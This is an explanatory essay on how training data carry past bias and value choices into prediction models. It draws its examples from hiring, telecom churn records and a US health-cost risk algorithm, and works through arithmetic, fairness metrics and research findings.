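# Is Training Data Neutral? How Records Carry Past Bias and Values into AI Models

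## What it would mean for data to be neutral

Training data are the recorded examples from which a machine-learning model learns to make predictions. A software company might use records of past customers, including who cancelled, to predict which current customers will leave. An employer might use records of past job applicants, including who was hired, to score new applications. Companies that sell prediction tools often call them objective because such records look like plain facts about what happened. Critics answer that people decided what to record, how to measure it and whom to include, and that a model learns those decisions along with the facts.

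HireVue, which sells automated scoring of job interviews, promised "consistent and objective treatment of all candidates" in its *2025 Explainability Statement*. It argued that human interviewers are inconsistent with one another, and even with themselves at different times of day, while its software applies the same algorithm to everyone. Sellers of customer software make similar claims. In *How Gainsight Redesigned the Customer Health Score*, Gainsight concedes that some parts of a customer health score are subjective, such as the quality of the relationship with a client's executives, but says that most "can be purely objective". Pendo advertises its churn predictions as a way to rank accounts by "behavioral signals, rather than gut feel".

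Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas wrote in Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* that data "are rarely neutral records". In their example, if an employer has never hired from a historically Black college, its records hold no evidence on how such graduates perform, and a model may learn to prefer other schools. They also had reason to distrust vendors' assurances, because their 2019 study with colleagues, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, reviewed the public statements of 18 vendors and found that the industry rarely discloses how it builds its assessments or checks them for bias.

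An older and more general objection comes from the history of science. Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson (2013), introducing the essay collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, took their title from the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker, who had called raw data "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". They argue that someone has to pick separate entries out of a continuous stream of events, which requires a prior idea of what counts as an entry. Barrowman likewise writes in *The New Atlantis* that even the first act of collection involves "intentions, assumptions, and choices". Gitelman and Jackson expressly deny that objectivity is a sham, although people often quote the slogan as if it meant that. They hold that objectivity is specific to its time and place, which still allows one dataset to be better than another.

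The two sides are partly addressing different questions. HireVue's promise of consistency is easy to keep, since any fixed formula treats identical answers identically, but a formula can be consistently unfair. The company partly concedes this. It trains its scoring on the judgments of expert human raters, and in *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* it grants that without care algorithms "can mimic human bias". Its remedy is to penalise the model during training for large score differences between demographic groups. This defends the use of corrected data, which is a more respectable position than claiming that the data were neutral to begin with.

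### Four senses of "neutral"

The word covers at least four separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Calling data neutral can mean that the records are accurate, that is, each entry matches the thing it describes. For example, anyone with access to the payroll can check whether an employee's leaving date is right.

A weaker claim is that the records contain errors that fall equally on all groups. If a clerk mistypes one date in twenty at random, the table is inaccurate but favors no group. Credit histories can fail this test even when they appear free of errors. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically done more of their borrowing informally, so these measures understate how reliably their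 members repay. People missing from the table can distort it in the same way. A lender learns who repays only from the applicants it lent to, a problem known as selective labels.

Calling data neutral can also mean that injustice did not shape the world the records describe. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish this claim from those above. They use "statistical bias" for a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement, and "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that the data capture correctly. If someone could measure crime perfectly, they say, the figures would have no statistical bias but would still reflect the social conditions behind crime and how a society defines it.

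The most demanding claim is that no value judgment went into making the records. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of American credit reports, which omit a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The deletion makes the record of what happened less complete, but somebody judged that a person should not carry a bankruptcy for life. Keeping it forever would also be a value judgment. It is hard to think of any table about people that passes this test, and *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) says that all training data "implicitly encode the choices of algorithm designers and other decision makers". Failing the test does not by itself discredit a dataset, because a value judgment may be a good one, and an open one does less harm than a hidden one.

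Housing records show how a dataset can pass one test of neutrality and fail another. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses the example of redlining, the practice by which American lenders and officials denied mortgages to Black neighbourhoods. A register that lists every family at its true address is accurate and has no errors that could fall more heavily on one group, but it still records where people live because of discrimination. In a country with no such history, a register that loses the addresses of one ethnic group more often than others is neither accurate nor even-handed, though the housing market it describes may be fair.

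More data can settle whether the addresses are right, but not whether their pattern is unjust. That judgment requires a view of how the world ought to be, which *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues has to come from philosophy. An inequality that has unjust causes and is accurately recorded in the data is usually called historical bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says it exists wherever a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex or race, and in principle should not. Because this definition depends on what should be the case, someone who believes the recorded differences are legitimate will find no historical bias in the same table.

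*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with image search. In 2018, women led 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies. A search for "CEO" that returned 5 percent women would match the facts, but Google chose to show a higher proportion of women.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues, by contrast, that a prediction should describe the world accurately, injustice included, and that whoever makes the decision should then correct for that injustice. If unemployed women are less likely than unemployed men to find a new job, an employment office needs to know that to help them. This argument seems right for an office that allocates help. It is less convincing in recruitment, where a ranked list of scores comes close to being the decision, because it relies on a well-meaning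 person to make the correction after seeing the scores.

### How a model learns from a table

Supervised learning, the standard way to build a predictor, starts from a table with one row for each past case. Most columns hold features, the recorded facts that the model may use, such as a job applicant's years of experience. One column holds the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as "hired" or "left". The label usually stands in for the target, which is what the employer wants to know, such as who would do the job well, because the table seldom has a column for the target itself.

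Fitting the model means searching through a family of formulas for the one whose predictions come closest to the labels on average. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes the quantity to minimise as

R(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of rows, xᵢ the features in row i, yᵢ the label, f a candidate formula, and the loss a penalty for missing. A common penalty is the square of the difference between prediction and label.

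Take 100 past applicants whose features are all the same. The firm hired 40 of them (label 1) and turned away 60 (label 0). Since the model cannot tell them apart, it must give all of them one score, p. The total squared error is 40(1 − p)² + 60p². That comes to 25 for p = 0.5 and 25 for p = 0.3, and it reaches its minimum of 24 at p = 0.4, which is exactly the share that the firm hired. The same holds in general. For cases with features x, the expected squared error of a guess f(x) splits into two parts:

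(variation of the labels around their average) + (f(x) − average label)²

No guess can reduce the variation in the labels, and the rest of the error is zero only when the guess equals the average label. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) therefore treats regression as the task of estimating that average for every combination of features. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states the same result for yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy, the penalty developers generally use for classification, so the result is not specific to squared error.

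A real model only approximates these averages, because it is trained on a finite number of rows and its family of formulas may be too simple to fit them. The calculation still doesn't use the target. If the label is "hired", a well-fitted model estimates how often past managers hired people with a given set of features, whatever their reasons were.

Suppose now that 50 of the 100 applicants were men and 50 were women, all equally able, and that the managers hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. If the table has no column for sex and the rows don't differ in any other way, everyone still scores 0.4, so the scores don't reflect the managers' preference for men. Deleting the column does what people hope it will in a table this simple.

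Suppose the table also has a column for career breaks, and that 40 of the women and 10 of the men have taken one. The managers ignored breaks and hired 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, whether or not they had taken one. Among the 50 applicants with a break, 8 women and 6 men got the job, so the average label is 0.28. Among the 50 without one, it is 0.52. The model therefore gives lower scores to applicants with a break. Women score about 0.33 on average and men about 0.47. The managers' gap of 40 percentage points has returned as a gap of 14, even though the table has no column for sex. The managers' prejudice against women also lowers the score of a man with a career break, who gets 0.28 from the model but would have had a 60 percent chance with the managers.

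The career break is a proxy here, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives first names on a résumé and browsing history as real examples, and adds that several harmless-looking features can together reveal sex or ethnicity. With enough such features, the gap in the example would rise back towards 40 points. How much of a pattern returns therefore depends on how well the features can express it. The model also cannot tell a prejudiced pattern from a useful one, since both reduce the error.

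In the example, the managers' decisions measured ability poorly, and more poorly for women than for men. This is label bias, a gap between label and target that differs between groups. It differs from historical bias, although the two often occur together. If women in some trade have less experience because employers shut them out of apprenticeships, a column for experience can be accurate and still contain historical bias. A manager who rates equally good work lower when a woman did it introduces label bias, because the rating itself is wrong.

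### Detecting unequal treatment

The simplest measure, the impact ratio, compares outcomes by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The managers in the example hired 20 percent of women and 60 percent of men, a ratio of 0.33. If the firm switches to the model and interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, it invites exactly the applicants without a career break: 40 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women. The ratio falls to 0.25 because the cutoff turns a moderate difference in scores into a larger difference in outcomes than the managers produced.

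Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates can count as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Barocas describe this as a rule of thumb, and an employer may defend a test that falls short by showing that it predicts some quality relevant to the job. They warn that if performance reviews are the measure of that quality and the reviewers were prejudiced, the employer shows only that the model predicts prejudice well. A ratio above 0.8 is also weak evidence of fairness, because a model could select men and women at equal rates while judging the men accurately and picking among the women at random.

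An impact ratio cannot show why the rates differ, because the groups may also differ in their qualifications. A correspondence experiment removes that difference by sending out applications that are identical except for signs of group membership, usually the name, and comparing the decisions. The method adapts an older one that used live testers. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers of similar age and education to car dealers. The testers wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Written applications make it far easier to hold everything else constant, and a researcher can give them to a model as easily as to a manager.

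The experiment can also miss bias. The model in the example has no column for names, so it would pass if the researcher changed only the name. It would still reject most women because of their career breaks.

### Is bias chiefly a data problem?

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is an unfair result that occurs once by accident.

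They then sort bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, habits and attitudes that are older than the system, as when a hiring model copies the preferences of past managers. Technical bias comes from how the system is built, as when a program lists equal candidates alphabetically and a recruiter stops reading partway through. Emergent bias appears only in use, after the people or the circumstances have changed. For example, a scoring formula that suited applicants straight from school may fail when the firm starts to recruit older people. Only preexisting bias closely matches the idea of biased records, so the scheme already implied that clean data would not be enough.

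The debate over this question became heated again in June 2020, after researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a system that generates a sharp portrait from a heavily pixelated one. A user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and blamed a training set made up mainly of white faces. In a post reproduced by The Gradient, he wrote that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the ethical AI team at Google, replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She had said in a conference tutorial earlier that month, VentureBeat reported, that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She said it was also about society, and that engineers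 could not shy away from that.

LeCun protested that he had never said "only". He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training minimises) and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that data had become the primary source, because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, whereas engineers used to design them by hand.

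In one of the technical replies, El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of loss matters even with data on the whole American population. He said squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might yield more Black faces. The direction of that guess is doubtful, because absolute error leads a model to the median, which in a lopsided population usually lies with the majority. In the table of 100 applicants, absolute error would give everyone a score of 0, because most of them were turned down. His general point still holds, since two losses applied to the same rows give different results.

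LeCun had a strong case about PULSE itself. *Bias in Plain Sight*, in The Batch, reports that PULSE's developers also blamed the racial imbalance of their training data, and that after they retrained the system on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent. But LeCun's preferred remedy, equalising how often each category appears in training, would not fix every system. Suresh and Guttag had already imagined two colleagues who try this. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model of job candidates trained on human ratings. Collecting more records of women doesn't change the results, because the new ratings come from the same raters.

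Ceccon and colleagues have since tested something close to this on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They removed growing shares of a disadvantaged group from the training data, up to all of it, and separately changed growing shares of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less damage than the field had assumed, and label bias combined with proxies could do far more. The experiment treats the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for some of these datasets, such as the one on reoffending. Even so, the results are evidence against balancing the groups as a general fix. They are still compatible with LeCun's broader claim, because wrong labels are part of the data too.

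Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "data". If the word covers the choice of label and the conduct of the people who produced the label, most of the bias in a hiring model is in the data. Gebru objected that stopping there excuses the developers. Loukides (2020) sided with her in *Power, Harms, and Data*, asking why PULSE had so few pictures of Black people if it needed them, and why nobody was surprised at the result. Some harms would remain even if the records were corrected. A letter in The Batch, *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, asked readers to imagine a system for lenders built on purely unbiased data. Loukides discussed the newsletter's example of payday loans, where a model might set the best interest rate for each customer while meeting some mathematical standard of fairness. In his view, the payday loan industry exists to take advantage of poor borrowers,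 and more accurate data would only make it better at that.

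## Customer churn records and the choices behind them

Churn is the loss of customers, and a churn model predicts which customers will leave. Before anyone can train one, someone at the company has to decide who counts as a customer, what counts as leaving and over what period, which facts to keep, and what the prediction is for. The records can still look neutral, because an account is either open or closed and nobody has to judge whether a customer was talented or trustworthy.

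### Building the table

Many people learn to build churn models on the same sample table, which IBM made to demonstrate its Cognos Analytics software. IBM's *Telco customer churn (11.1.3+)* (2019) describes a fictional company that provided home phone and internet services to 7,043 customers in California. The version that most people copy has 21 columns: a customer ID, a yes-or-no label called Churn, and 19 features, including gender, senior status, contract type, payment method, monthly charges and tenure (the number of months with the company).

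These customers are fictional, though users easily forget it. Mendeley Data's *Telco customer churn IBM dataset* (2026), a copy from July 2026, calls the table a "real-world" benchmark. The table cannot show how real customers behave, but it shows clearly what someone building a churn dataset has to decide.

Churn records depend on who is counted as the customer. Each row has one gender, although a home phone line usually serves a household. In *Utilizing data sampling techniques on algorithmic fairness for customer churn prediction*, Maw, Haw and Ho (2022) remark that telecom records may contain few women because men usually sign up for the whole household. If a wife decides to change provider and the contract is in her husband's name, the table will show that a man left.

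The definition of leaving is also inconsistent. IBM's page defines churned customers in one place as those who left "within the last month" and in another as those who left "this quarter". Someone who closed an account in July, the first month of the quarter, could count as churned under the quarterly definition but not the monthly one. The copy on Hugging Face uses the month, and a machine-learning tutorial, ts-azure-services' *The Dataset*, uses the quarter. The tutorial also assumes that customers who leave never return and that the company has a rigorous process for deciding who has churned. The company is fictional, but analysts at real companies often have to assume that such a process exists too.

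IBM's fuller version of the sample adds a reason for each departure, in five categories: attitude, competitor, dissatisfaction, price and other. None is specifically for non-payment, so a customer whom the company disconnected for an unpaid bill would have to go under "other", or under "price", which would wrongly suggest that the customer chose to leave.

The choice of period also affects which customers count as having left. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts a table from a real Iranian telecom company that covers 3,150 customers over a year. The features summarise the first nine months, and the label is the customer's status at the end of the twelfth. The gap gives the company three months to act. It also means someone who quits in the tenth month and comes back in the twelfth counts as having stayed.

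The versions also differ in their columns. IBM's fuller version gives each customer's postcode and age in years. The common copy drops the postcode and records only whether the customer is 65 or older, so nobody can use it to check whether a model treats people of 30 differently from people of 50. Maw and colleagues worked with records from Telekom Malaysia in which the threshold for seniors is 60 and there is a column for race. The Telco sample has no race column, so it can't be used to compare racial groups. The fuller version also contains a "churn score" that another IBM program calculated, so a student who leaves that column in is partly training a model to copy an older one.

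### Two definitions, two riskier groups

Suppose a phone company has 1,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B. Over a year, 100 customers in A leave by choice and the company cuts off another 20 for not paying. In B, 80 leave by choice and the company cuts off 80. The churn rates depend on how the analyst counts the customers who were cut off.

| What counts as leaving | Group A | Group B |
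|---|---|---|
| Every closed account | 12% | 16% |
| Leaving by choice, with cut-off customers counted as staying | 10% | 8% |
| Leaving by choice, with cut-off customers removed from the table | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Every account still closed after three months, if half of those cut off pay and return | 11% | 12% |

If the features reveal group membership, directly or through a proxy such as a postcode, a model's scores will move towards these rates. A company that can afford to offer a discount to only one group will then choose group B if it counts every closure as churn, and group A if it counts only the closures that customers chose.

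Every entry in all four versions can be accurate, so checking the table against the billing system would reveal no errors. The right definition depends on what the company wants to know. To forecast next year's revenue, it should count every closed account, since a disconnected customer pays nothing. To win people back from a competitor, it should count only the customers who chose to leave. The most likely mistake is to build the table for the forecast and then let the marketing team use it to send out discounts. The offers would go mainly to B, where half of the closures were disconnections, and a ten percent discount may do little for a customer who is three months behind on their bills and needs a payment plan.

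If churn includes only customers who chose to leave, and those who were cut off count as staying, the records will list 80 people in B as retained even though they no longer have a phone line. Removing cut-off customers from the data avoids this, but then the model learns nothing about the people who had trouble paying.

### What the company did before anyone left

A churn record also reflects what the company charged, how well it served its customers and whether they had another provider to switch to. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (Gaddamwar, 2026) reports that about 42.7 percent of customers on monthly contracts in the Telco sample left, compared with 11.3 percent on one-year contracts and 2.8 percent on two-year contracts. The company probably caused part of this gap, because a long contract makes it expensive to leave. The record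 doesn't distinguish a satisfied customer from one who dislikes the service but stays because the contract has 18 months left.

Of the fibre-optic customers, 41.9 percent left, compared with 19.0 percent of those on DSL, an older and slower kind of line. Gaddamwar suggests that fibre customers pay more and so find a rival's promotion more tempting. IBM's notes on the sample point instead to poor equipment, because customers who left for a competitor's better devices had given satisfaction scores of only 1 or 2. At a real company, the first explanation would call for lower prices and the second for new modems, but the label is the same in both cases.

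The notes also describe ten postcodes around San Diego with the highest churn, where most of the leavers said a competitor had made them a better offer. IBM infers that a new rival had moved into the area. Before the rival arrived, the same people, with the same complaints, would have appeared in the table as loyal. If a poor or rural district has only one provider, its residents will have low churn scores, and a company that sends discounts to likely leavers won't offer them any. Even a correct record of who left would then carry forward earlier decisions about where to lay cables.

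Past retention offers also affect churn records, and can lead a model to favour the group that received fewer of them. If a company has for years sent its offers mainly to group A, and they worked, the records will show that A's customers tend to stay. Unless the table has a column for the offers, a model will rate A's customers as unlikely to leave and direct the next round of offers to group B.

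### Who will leave and who can be persuaded

Companies rarely want a churn prediction for its own sake. They want to keep customers, and for that they need to know whom an offer would persuade. Marketing researchers call the difference an offer makes its lift:

lift = (chance of leaving without the offer) − (chance of leaving with it)

Suppose an offer would cut one type of customer's chance of leaving from 80 percent to 78, and another type's from 30 percent to 15. A churn model ranks the first type far higher, but 100 offers would prevent only two departures among those customers, compared with fifteen among the second type.

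The marketing scholar Eva Ascarza tested the difference in field experiments for her paper *Retention Futility*. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-Odell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Contacting the customers most likely to leave sometimes raised churn. An offer can backfire even when it is in the customer's interest. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes a randomised study by Ascarza and two colleagues of 65,000 mobile phone users in South America, in which customers were more likely to leave if the company encouraged them to move to plans that suited them better. Perhaps the call prompted customers who had not thought about their phone bill for years to consider other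 providers.

Lift can again change which group gets the discount. In the example, A looks riskier if the company counts only departures by choice. But suppose the discount would persuade 10 percent of those leavers in A to stay, and 30 percent in B. Offering it to A would keep 10 customers and offering it to B would keep 24, so B should get it.

An ordinary churn table cannot supply these numbers, because it shows each customer either with an offer or without one, and the company usually had reasons for choosing who got one. The company can estimate them by assigning offers at random and comparing the results. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that even then, the average of a model's individual lift predictions for a group can differ from the effect the experiment measured for that group, partly because training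 minimises error across all customers rather than within each group. Adding a column for group membership does not reliably fix this.

Their correction shifts each group's predictions towards the measured effect, but shifts them less when the group is small or the measurement is noisy. It can change who gets an offer, and sometimes lowers profit. They use "group bias" to mean an estimation error, so a company could use a model free of it and still send nearly all the discounts to one sex.

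### Is choosing a definition a value judgment?

An argument in the philosophy of science holds that nobody can avoid value judgments by sticking to the evidence. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* traces it to C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner in the mid-twentieth century. Evidence never makes a general hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a question of values. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 under the name of inductive risk. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies it to machine learning. In her example, an engineer would accept more mistakes from a program that recognises people to switch on an office light than from one that recognises people to stop a self-driving car from hitting them.

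Gaddamwar's test set held 1,409 of the invented customers, about 374 of whom had left. The published scores imply that logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features, missed 81 of the leavers and wrongly flagged 278 people who stayed. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, missed 146 leavers and wrongly flagged 158 stayers. LightGBM made fewer mistakes in total, 304 against 359, but logistic regression is the better choice if missing a leaver costs more than about 1.8 times as much as wasting an offer. That ratio can't be determined from the data. It is only a financial question here, but it would also be a moral one if the offers were loans or medical care instead of discounts.

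The German sociologist Max Weber made the best-known case for keeping values and findings apart in the early 1900s, before Rudner's argument. He accepted that a scholar's values determine which questions are worth asking. But he held that once the question is chosen, the answer should be valid for everyone, including people who do not share those values.

For the invented phone company, this works up to a point. A manager who favours A and a manager who favours B will both get 16 percent for B if they count every closed account. Their values may have led them to prefer different definitions, but neither can dispute the other's arithmetic. Johnson would not object to this much. She notes that both sides of the debate accept that values guide which research people take up, and that they disagree about the role of values in inference itself.

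Weber's division becomes harder to keep once somebody trains a model, because developers often build a view about which errors matter more into the probabilities, before managers apply their own values by choosing a cutoff. In the Telco data, 26.5 percent of customers left. Gaddamwar raised that share to half in the training data by adding synthetic leavers, each a blend of a real leaver and a similar one. This technique, SMOTE, helps a model catch more of the rare cases, but it also inflates the scores, as Gaddamwar acknowledges. Balancing the classes in this way multiplies the predicted odds of leaving by about 2.8, so a score of 0.70, where Gaddamwar's high-risk tier begins, corresponds to a real chance of roughly 46 percent. A manager who read the score as the real chance would be acting on the developer's decision to worry more about missed leavers.

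Some developers make the same kind of decision openly. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a loss function that penalises errors according to the profit the company expects from keeping each customer. In two field experiments, this loss function produced more profitable campaigns than competing models. It also gives little weight during training to mistakes about customers who bring in little money.

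Johnson's main argument starts from the fact that any finite set of data fits many different rules, so a learning program needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules. She argues that scientific values like accuracy and simplicity cannot be separated from social ones, though philosophers have tried. Her example is a sleeping drug whose clinical trials ignored differences in metabolism between men and women, and women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard made the analysis simpler, but it also expressed a social assumption about whose body counts as normal. She allows that one might keep values out of a single step, the updating of probabilities on fixed evidence, but thinks that machine learning confined to that step would be of very little use.

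Sterkenburg finds some of this reasoning "too quick", because learning methods often have good mathematical justifications that don't depend on politics. But he agrees that engineers make value judgments when they put those justifications into practice. He also borrows the philosopher Ward's distinction between a person's motive for a choice and the reasons that justify it. In the churn case, a manager whose bonus depends on a low churn rate has a selfish motive for leaving out the customers who were cut off, but leaving them out may still be the right choice for a discount campaign.

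Weber's position therefore still holds in a limited form. Once churn is defined, the churn rate is as objective as any other business measure. It is no longer objective when people leave out the definition and restate "16 percent of B's accounts closed" as "B's customers are disloyal".

### What studies of churn and targeting have found

There is little evidence that churn models have harmed anyone. The studies mostly measure how a model's scores differ between groups in a few datasets, and do not follow customers to see who received an offer and what the others lost. It is often unclear whether a high score helps or hurts a customer, because the company may respond with a discount or may stop spending money on someone it expects to lose.

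Maw and colleagues drew 100,000 records from 2011 out of Telekom Malaysia's database and made three tables in which 5, 15 or 30 percent of customers had left. They trained six kinds of model on each table and compared how often the models predicted that women and men would leave. With the 5 percent table, the models predicted leaving 0.64 to 0.86 times as often for women as for men. After the researchers added synthetic leavers with SMOTE or a similar method, a routine technical step, the models predicted leaving more often for women, at 1.28 to 1.34 times the rate for men.

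The paper describes the result as discrimination against women, but if flagged customers get a discount, women gained from it. The original gaps were also less than one percentage point. The figures after resampling may be unreliable. In the 5 percent table, one model's accuracy was 99 percent when the researchers duplicated leavers but only 84 percent when they deleted stayers, which suggests that copies of the same customer ended up in both the training and test data.

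Age may matter more than sex. *TowerDebias* (2024) proposes a method for removing unfairness from predictions. In its tests, a logistic regression's churn scores had a correlation of 0.7 with age (1 is a perfect correlation), while the correlation for other models was about 0.35. The method brought the correlation below 0.1 with little loss of accuracy. The paper calls its table "Iranian Churn", but the columns, which include credit score, balance and estimated salary, look like a bank's and do not match the Iranian telecom table at UCI. Without knowing whose customers these were, we cannot tell whether the link with age reflects how the company treated older people or something else about them.

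De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, looked at retention offers directly. They argue that a gap in scores matters only among customers whose scores are high enough to earn an offer, and they train models to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' highest scores

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts. They tried this on a public telecom table of 7,032 customers, apparently IBM's sample with a few rows missing, and on a company's private records of 44,942. In the private data about 42 percent of one sex had left and 49 percent of the other. In the public table the proportions they report imply that men and women left at almost the same rate, about 26 percent. To have a bias to remove, the researchers had to create one by changing between a quarter and three quarters of one sex's "stayed" labels to "left".

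In both tables they could substantially reduce the gap in scores with only a small loss of predictive performance. The loss on the public table may be overstated, because they changed the labels before setting aside the test data. If a model ignored the invented bias, some of its correct predictions would have been counted as errors. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on unaltered labels.

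Targeting systems that learn from clicks raise a different problem. Pendo promises behavioural signals in place of gut feel, which assumes that the two differ. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) audited two of Facebook's algorithms. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends, but they found no detectable bias in the feature that suggests new friends. They suspect that much online behaviour is automatic. If so, a log of that behaviour may record users' gut feelings.

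The best-known remedy for biased targeting comes from Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*. They warn that deleting a protected attribute such as gender or race often makes the problem worse, because related features remain and nobody can detect the bias any more. Their method starts from causal forests, which repeatedly split customers into smaller sets, each time choosing the split that best separates people who respond to an offer from people who do not. BEAT adds a penalty for splits that also separate the protected groups. The company can then keep personalising its offers, using only the variation in response that is unrelated to group membership.

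Ascarza and Israeli tested BEAT in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants. The tests show that BEAT can balance an allocation, but they don't establish that unbalanced retention offers were doing serious harm beforehand. BEAT also discards some information on purpose, so if women respond more to a particular discount, the company may not act on that difference. Because the penalty depends on knowing who belongs to which group, a company whose table has no column for race cannot use BEAT to balance its offers by race.

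## Records that measure the wrong thing for some groups

Some labels mean different things for different groups. Suppose two patients each have $5,000 in hospital bills for the year. One saw a doctor whenever she felt ill, while the other could not get time off work and went only in an emergency. Both bills are correct, but an insurer that uses them to judge illness will underestimate how ill the second patient is.

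### The label as target plus error

A simple formula describes the problem:

label = target + error

Many errors do little harm. An error that averages zero for everyone drops out of the predictions, because a well-fitted model estimates the average label. An error with the same average for everyone shifts all the scores by that amount and leaves the ranking alone. The trouble starts when the average error differs between groups. If b(g) is the average error in group g, a perfectly fitted model that has a column for the group predicts

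f(x, g) = (average target for people with features x in group g) + b(g)

Suppose patients in groups A and B both need $10,000 worth of care a year. Patients in A receive all of it, but patients in B receive only $8,000 worth because they live further from a clinic. Cost as a label for need is accurate for A but $2,000 too low for B. A model trained on that label will therefore predict $10,000 for A and $8,000 for B, however many such records it learns from.

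As in the hiring example, deleting the group column may only spread the error over more people. If the error depends on nothing but the group, the model then predicts

f(x) = (average target for people with features x) + Σ P(g | x) × b(g)

where P(g | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to group g. In a postcode where 80 percent of residents belong to B, the prediction for everyone is 10,000 − 0.8 × 2,000, or $8,400. In a postcode where 20 percent do, it is $9,600.

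Under the formula, when the model has a group column, a patient in A with a score of $8,000 needs $8,000 worth of care, while a patient in B with the same score needs $10,000. So if the label understates need in one group, patients in that group should be sicker than other patients with the same score. Researchers can test for this, but only with a second measure of need that does not come from the bills.

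### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use prediction software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' health records from a large academic hospital, a level of access that outside researchers seldom get to commercial software.

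The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's future costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider whether it would help those above the 55th.

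In the test described above, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26 percent. The software treated the two groups as equally needy, although the Black patients were considerably sicker.

The label explains why. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They went to the emergency room more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Patients with the same level of illness did not all get the same care, and less money was spent on Black patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives likely reasons. Poorer patients use medical services less, even with insurance, because of time and distance. Black patients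 who have experienced prejudice from doctors may also trust them less and ask for less care.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether the software predicts its own label equally well for both groups, which it did, as Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. The second is the impact ratio, which compares the groups' selection rates. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 18 percent of the programme, so white patients entered it at about 0.6 times the rate of Black patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group.

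Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also tried other labels, and according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from predictions based only on future cost or only on future illness reduced the bias by 84 percent. That fits their diagnosis that the label was the problem, because changing it would have done little if the cause were the features or too few Black patients in the data. When the study came out, the team was already working with the software's developer on a correction.

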